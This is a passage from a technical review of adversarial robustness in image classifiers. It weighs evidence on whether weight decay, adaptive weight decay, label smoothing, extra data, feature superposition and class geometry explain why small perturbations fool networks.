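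Overfitting alone seems unlikely to produce such a narrow peak. Increasing weight decay by a quarter, from 0.0004 to 0.0005, improved accuracy under PGD by 4.5 points, as much as Pang and colleagues gained by more than doubling it. The peak is also at the default setting of Du and colleagues, who probably chose the learning rate and stopping point with that default in mind. Retuning both for each weight decay value might well have flattened the curve.

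A difference of a few points between two defences may only reflect the weight decay each team happened to use, which makes defences hard to compare.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed weight decay coefficient λ can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) tested a range of fixed values on CIFAR-10. Small values allowed robust overfitting, and large ones kept the network from fitting the training images. Even the best value, 0.00089, left some robust overfitting.

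Each training step changes the weights in two ways. The gradient of the loss, ∇w, pulls them towards a better fit, and weight decay pulls them towards zero with strength λ‖w‖. Adaptive weight decay keeps the ratio of the two pulls constant by resetting λ at every step:

λₜ = λ_awd · ‖∇wₜ‖ / ‖wₜ‖

Suppose λ_awd is 0.022, the weights have length 10 and the gradient has length 0.5. Then λ is 0.0011, and the pull towards zero is 2.2% as strong as the gradient. If the gradient grows to 2, λ rises to 0.0044. To avoid sudden jumps, the method averages each new value with the previous average, giving them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and then updates the network as usual:

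w ← w − η(∇w + λ̄w)

where λ̄ is the averaged value. The extra computation is negligible.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best adaptive setting with the best fixed one on six datasets, and the adaptive setting gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack on all of them. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, from 22.5% to 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 32.4% to 39.2% on a set of flower photographs, but by only half a point on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except the flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points.

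Their figures also allow a rough check on whether the networks overfitted less. They report the total training objective and the length of the weights, so we can subtract the weight penalty to get the loss on attacked training images. On CIFAR-100, this loss is about 0.01 with fixed weight decay and 1.47 with adaptive weight decay. The adaptive network, which is more robust, fitted its training data far less closely, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

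On CIFAR-10, the corresponding losses are about 0.02 and 0.06. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the two networks misclassified at most about 3% and 9% of the attacked training images. Yet they misclassified 55% and 50% of the attacked test images. AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used in training, which explains some of the difference, but a large gap remains. Adaptive weight decay made this network more robust but left it heavily overfitted.

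Better optimisation may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive network had a much lower value of the fixed-λ objective than the network trained on that objective (0.08 against 0.58). Training with a fixed λ had therefore stopped far above the minimum of its objective.

The CIFAR-10 baseline also looks weak. Pang and colleagues got 52.2% under AutoAttack, higher than both of these results, from a similar but slightly deeper network with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005. The comparison isn't exact, because they used a different learning-rate schedule and Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images. Still, it suggests that a good schedule can provide much of the adaptive rule's benefit. On a slightly deeper network, combining the adaptive rule with a newer optimiser raised accuracy to 54.0%.

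Adaptive weight decay also reduced the harm from wrong labels in ordinary training. Ghiasi and colleagues trained two CIFAR-100 networks on correct labels, one with each kind of weight decay, and both were about 70% accurate. When they retrained the networks with 20% of the labels flipped, the adaptive one was about 4 points more accurate. They suggest that mislabelled images produce large gradients late in training, which strengthens the adaptive penalty.

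### Memorised labels and hard examples

If a network cannot recognise an attacked image from patterns the image shares with others, it can still lower its training loss by memorising the label. Dong and colleagues showed that networks can memorise even random labels during adversarial training and suggested that fitting labels with complete certainty causes robust overfitting.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of the overfitting to a minority of difficult images. They ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by how often a network misclassified each one during training. After the learning rate fell, accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same, even under attack. Accuracy on the 10,000 hardest rose sharply, and robust test accuracy began to drop at the same time.

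Removing those 10,000 images from the training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, even though the network had a fifth less data. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. The hard images did help with ordinary classification, since clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7% without them. The benefit of removing them shrank as the perturbation budget got smaller.

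A further experiment compared training on the 10,000 hardest images with training on the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training gave similar clean accuracy, 77.6% with the hardest images and 78.5% with the easiest. Adversarial training on the easiest images gave 39.6% accuracy on new images under attack, but training on the hardest gave only 8.7%, which is worse than guessing.

Lee and colleagues also found that a network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it trained on them and 0% if it did not. This gap suggests memorisation, but the selection inflates it, since they had picked those images because networks kept getting them wrong. Similarly, their theorem that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes as a premise that hard examples contain no pattern that is reliable under attack on new data.

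Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels left robust accuracy about the same, whereas random labels on the 5,000 easiest reduced it throughout training. This is the clearest test of the effect of mislabelling. Paleka and Sanyal's work on human labelling errors supports the result, since people tend to mislabel unusual images and those errors did little damage. So fitting hard images seems to cause some of the harm, but whether their labels are right hardly matters.

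Several remedies make the training labels less certain. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Lee and colleagues make the smoothing proportional to each image's difficulty, so the easiest image keeps its full label. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% under adaptive auto attack, a stronger test than PGD, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave only 52.0%, so it matters which images the regularisation acts on.

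Label smoothing can also mask gradients, as it appears to have done on SVHN. Accuracy there rose from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under the stronger attack.

Another approach, adversarial weight perturbation, regularises the weights directly. It changes both the weights and the images in the direction that raises the loss, so the network has to learn to tolerate small changes to both. In tests by Lee and colleagues it reached 55.5% under the stronger attack, and adding their label smoothing raised this to 56.1%. The small gain suggests that the two methods mostly fix the same problem.

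### More data and the current record

A theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* explains why a training set that is large enough for accuracy on clean images can be too small for robustness to attack. In a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. This holds for any learning method, so regularisation can make better use of the available data but cannot remove the need for more.

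Extra images don't need human labels. Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images, then trained the network on equal numbers of these and CIFAR-10 images. This was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, with a robust error of 40.2% at its best. Early stopping was still necessary because robust error varied by almost ten points late in training and averaged 47.1% at the end.

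Adding half a million roughly labelled images helped adversarial training, and so did removing 10,000 well-chosen ones. A larger sample gives the network more patterns that hold up under attack, but the network mainly memorises the hardest images.

In 2020, Pang and colleagues set a record for CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data simply by retraining TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005, which gave about 54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues report a best result of 57.8%, which they reached by combining unlabelled extra images with their difficulty-based smoothing. Both results are well below the leading entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these tests, which had passed 70% by 2024 using large networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

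The largest improvements have come from data and scale, with weight decay contributing less. The benefit of more data partly supports the overfitting explanation, since a larger training set makes overfitting less likely. But even the most robust networks so far misclassify more than a fifth of images under attack, and they needed adversarial training to reach that accuracy.

### Overfitting to the attack

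Adversarial training that uses a one-step attack can fail in a different way, called catastrophic overfitting. Training with PGD is slow because each image needs many gradient calculations, so some researchers use FGSM, a one-step attack, instead. The network may then suddenly become almost perfectly resistant to FGSM-like perturbations while losing all resistance to PGD.

Catastrophic overfitting is overfitting to an attack, whereas robust overfitting is overfitting to a sample of images. Rice and colleagues point out that the two are easy to tell apart, because a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately, while robust overfitting shows up only on new images. Avoiding one does not prevent the other. In their experiments, smaller FGSM steps eliminated catastrophic overfitting, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% as training went on.

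Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 using one-step training with a budget of 16/255. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 47.4% of images attacked with FGSM, compared with 39.4% of clean images and none of those attacked with PGD.

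One explanation for catastrophic overfitting is that the perturbation itself reveals the true label. FGSM uses that label to compute each perturbation, so perturbations for the same class can share a faint pattern. The network learns to read the label from this pattern, much as a backdoored network responds to a hidden trigger planted in its training data. When Zhao and colleagues added a term that discouraged such shared patterns, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, which supports this explanation.

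They also found that the affected networks contained a few weights far larger than the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers kept training stable in all three runs on CIFAR-10. The final network had 36.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 15.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 0% under both attacks without the penalty.

Networks trained with an ordinary L2 penalty still lost their robustness late in training, on average over three runs. Zhao and colleagues do not give the penalty's strength in their account of this test, so a better-chosen λ might have done more. But the failure is plausible, because L2 regularisation shrinks all the weights and can still leave a few large ones in place if they reduce the loss enough. The method that worked reliably against this kind of overfitting targeted the weights that the network seemed to be using as a shortcut.

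## Tests of whether adversarial perturbations carry signal that generalises

In experiments, most adversarial perturbations at the usual budgets also fool networks trained on other images, and a new network can learn something useful from them. Neither would happen if a network's vulnerability came from quirks of its training set. The overfitting account fits the very smallest perturbations better, and those are the ones it is meant to explain.

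### Transfer between training sets

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first test in 2013. They split the MNIST training images in half, trained networks on each half, and tested adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half against a network trained on the other. The examples lost much of their effect but still raised the second network's error.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their linear explanation. Two linear classifiers that generalise well should learn similar weights, even when trained on different samples, so a perturbation aligned with one set of weights is also aligned with the other.

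Fitted noise would not produce this agreement, because different samples contain different mislabelled images, which tilt the boundary in different directions. Two random directions in 700 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√700, or about 0.04, so a perturbation that exploits one tilt would have about 4% of its effect on a boundary tilted in the other direction. Noise could explain only the part of the effect that disappears when the training set changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* reports that perturbations made for weakly regularised models transferred less often, which is consistent with this explanation.

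### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial perturbations alone. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

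E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

To build their dataset, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for every training image. They then perturbed each image with 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign it to its target class, keeping the perturbation within an L2 norm of 0.5. Spread over an image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that size typically changes each value by about 2 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Finally, they relabelled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network on these images.

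In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they gave every class the next class's label, so cats were labelled "deer" and dogs were labelled "frog". The perturbed cats still look like cats to a person, so every label in the second version looks wrong. They then tested both new networks on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine broad ImageNet classes |
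|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When each training image is labelled as the next class, a network that relied on visible content would do even worse, because it would classify every test cat as a deer. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns that the perturbations added and that also occur in unperturbed images of the target class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

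The same kind of pattern helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images labelled with the next class. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

They also made an ordinarily trained network more robust by changing its training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image. An ordinary network trained on these new images had an accuracy of 85.4% on clean images and 48.2% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25. When they built the images using an ordinary network's activations instead, the accuracies were 87.7% and 0.8%. Weight decay (0.0005) and the other listed training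 settings were the same in both cases, so the large difference in robustness arose without any change in explicit regularisation.

That robustness held only against small perturbations. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained on such images kept 42.2% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the network had still learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them.

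### How far the inference goes

These results refute the idea that adversarial perturbations are only quirks of a training sample. They don't show that every perturbation carries useful signal, and Ilyas and colleagues say that other causes of adversarial examples may exist alongside non-robust features.

The size of the perturbations matters most here, because Tanay and Griffin's claim is about the smallest ones and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues mostly tests larger ones. An attack with a budget of 0.25, half of what Ilyas and colleagues used to relabel images, already cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 4.5%. Their procedure also kept lowering the loss on the target class after the image had crossed the decision boundary, which probably added more of the target's features than a minimal perturbation would.

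A less serious problem is that some robust features of the target class may have leaked into the perturbed images. Gabriel Goh found a small amount of leakage in the version with random targets. Leakage can't explain the results of the other version, where the robust features point to the wrong answer.

Researchers also disagree about how useful non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), these features lose most of their usefulness when a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They are therefore useful for fewer kinds of learning than ordinary visual features, but they still predict the labels of new images, which memorised noise does not. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose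 or a cat's whiskers.

### Useful features and boundary tilting

Ilyas and colleagues present their result as evidence against boundary tilting, but it fits type 1 adversarial examples well, because a low-variance direction that improves accuracy is a non-robust feature.

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the second class lies to the right of the first and, on average, 0.6 higher. Suppose we move every input of the first class up by 0.6 and every input of the second down by 0.6, then swap the labels. The horizontal coordinate now indicates the wrong class, as the visible content did in the relabelled photographs. But the most accurate linear classifier for the relabelled data relies on the vertical coordinate, and it misclassifies only 0.2% of ordinary inputs. If the original boundary had tilted towards pure noise, shifts in that direction would not have helped the new classifier,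 and it would have done worse than guessing.

Regularisation can make a classifier more robust in this situation even though there is no overfitting to remove. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with covariance Σ and worked out what a classifier learns if it fits the distribution under an L2 attack. For small enough budgets, it learns the true means but replaces the covariance with

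½Σ + cI + √(cΣ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and c tends to grow with the budget. If c is 0.1 in the example, the classifier treats the vertical variance as 0.137 instead of 0.01, while the horizontal variance rises only from 4 to 4.2. It therefore relies less on the vertical coordinate. A ridge penalty has a similar effect, since it also adds a multiple of the identity to the covariance.

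The non-robust features account therefore predicts that a strong enough weight penalty will increase robustness by suppressing fragile but useful features, which will also reduce clean accuracy somewhat. The sweeps on handwritten digits often showed this pattern once the penalty was large. For deep networks, a more direct test would be to attack networks trained with different values of λ and compare how much a new network learns from each set of perturbations. If weak regularisation adds type 2 examples, the new network should learn less from the perturbations of weakly regularised networks. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Crawford and colleagues ran this test.

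### Perturbations that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran replied to the relabelling experiment by constructing adversarial examples without the useful signal. The attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping the predictions of a group of similarly trained networks at the original class, so it has to exploit a weakness that only the first network has.

Crawford and colleagues rebuilt both relabelled training sets with this attack. Networks trained on them scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the next class's label, so they had learned almost nothing that applied to ordinary images. A random combination of small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes returned 86% of the perturbed images to their original class, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the target class 95% of the time.

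Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples that do not rely on useful features "adversarial bugs". To measure how common they are, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

(change in the copies' output from original to perturbed image) / (average difference in output between real images of the two classes)

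A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 means the perturbation affects only the attacked network. The table counts successful attacks with a value below 0.1 as bugs. It compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Bugs among successful attacks, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Bugs among successful attacks, SAM |
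|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255, the budget most studies use. This agrees with the relabelling results, because Ilyas and colleagues had allowed an L2 perturbation of 0.5, and manipulating useful features needed only 0.38 on average.

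SAM mainly reduced the bugs. If we count every misclassified image as a successful attack, bugs at 1/255 fell from about 22% of all images to about 6%, while other successful attacks rose from 12% to 15%. The average perturbation needed to manipulate useful features stayed at 0.38 with SAM, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

### Are bugs the same as type 2 examples?

Adversarial bugs resemble type 2 examples in some ways. They tend to need the smallest perturbations, they carry little signal that generalises, and a form of regularisation removes many of them without weakening the network's useful features. Among the experiments on perturbation signal, these findings best support the overfitting claim.

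However, the two definitions can disagree. Type 2 depends on whether a less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate, whereas a bug depends on how copies of the network, trained on the same images, respond. If all five copies memorised the same mislabelled photograph, a perturbation towards it could fool them all and so count as using a feature, even though it came from overfitting. Conversely, a weakness caused by one network's random starting weights would count as a bug even if that network had fitted no noise.

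Crawford and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.0005 and did not report whether sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduced the train-test gap on clean images or the number of memorised labels. They linked bugs to a sharply curved loss around the perturbed image, which might be caused by overfitting or by something else. Training the copies on separate samples would distinguish quirks of the training set from useful features much better.

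### Features that share too few dimensions

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Each feature then interferes slightly with others. This does little harm on natural images, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many interfering features together.

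Packing features into fewer dimensions can make a layer more vulnerable to attack even without overfitting. If a layer packs 100 features of unit length evenly into 20 dimensions, an attacker who changes the features by a total L2 length of 1 can shift the reading of any one of them by √(100/20), or about 2.2. If each feature had its own dimension, the largest shift would be 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability in small artificial networks closely followed the number of features per dimension, but expressed hesitation about extending this to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial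 training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because they had no way to control superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features, on versions of an 18-layer residual network. Reconstruction was more accurate for the adversarially trained versions, which suggests less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training might make activity easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

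Superposition and non-robust features may be part of the same explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled images because attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built artificial data with 30 strong and 70 weak features. Adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. This is not very surprising, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack budget was roughly 1, so an attacker could easily overwhelm them.

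*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of regularisation. In its artificial task, an input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced a perturbation that changed the network's answer but not the correct one. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 92% for five classes to 33.5% for 20.

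These networks also show that poor transfer can have causes other than overfitting. When the parts of the input were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Interference caused the vulnerability in both cases. Some of the adversarial bugs found by Crawford and colleagues could therefore come from features that different networks happened to arrange differently.

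Unlike the overfitting account, superposition gives a reason to expect that strong weight decay could make a network more vulnerable. Strong weight decay tends to confine a network's activity to fewer dimensions, which forces features closer together. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Capturing 95% of the variation took 29 of the 384 available dimensions at a weight decay of 0.1, but only 6 when weight decay was raised to 2.0.

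Stevinson and colleagues then checked whether interference predicted the side effects of attacks. For example, an attack that makes a model classify a truck as a car may also lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship". The correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as weight decay increased. They conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerability.

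The sweep supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that regularisation changes which attacks work, but the paper does not report accuracy under attack for the different values of weight decay. In a related experiment, narrowing a layer near the end of the network from ten dimensions to two raised the same correlation from 0.16 to 0.89. Accuracy under attack fell only from 13.8% to 11.5%, while clean accuracy fell by more than 30 points. Attacks can therefore match interference much more closely with almost no change in robustness.

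### Classes that fill the space of images

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including those that look like noise to a person. If this set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will lie close to it.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident in the chosen class. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied with the participation ratio

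(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, it was about 10. For the images that a standard network assigned to a class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack generally had lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. In their simplified model, a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

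(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For CIFAR-10-sized images, it falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears, because the sampling method produces part of the correlation. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is easy to fool, the search can stop after a tiny change, leaving the samples almost as varied as the noise. A high participation ratio may therefore partly measure how close the class is to random images.

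Salvatore and colleagues found equally extreme values in CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and text to match one with the other. The set of images that closely matched a description of a bedroom had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, and so did the set for a string of gibberish. Memorised training images are unlikely to explain the gibberish result, since no photographs correspond to that text.

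On this account, regularisation should help only if it reduces the dimension of these sets, whether or not it also reduces overfitting. Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks that differed in architecture, training data and training method, but did not vary regularisation separately. Measuring the sets in networks that differ only in weight decay would test the prediction, particularly if the samples started from something less varied than random noise.
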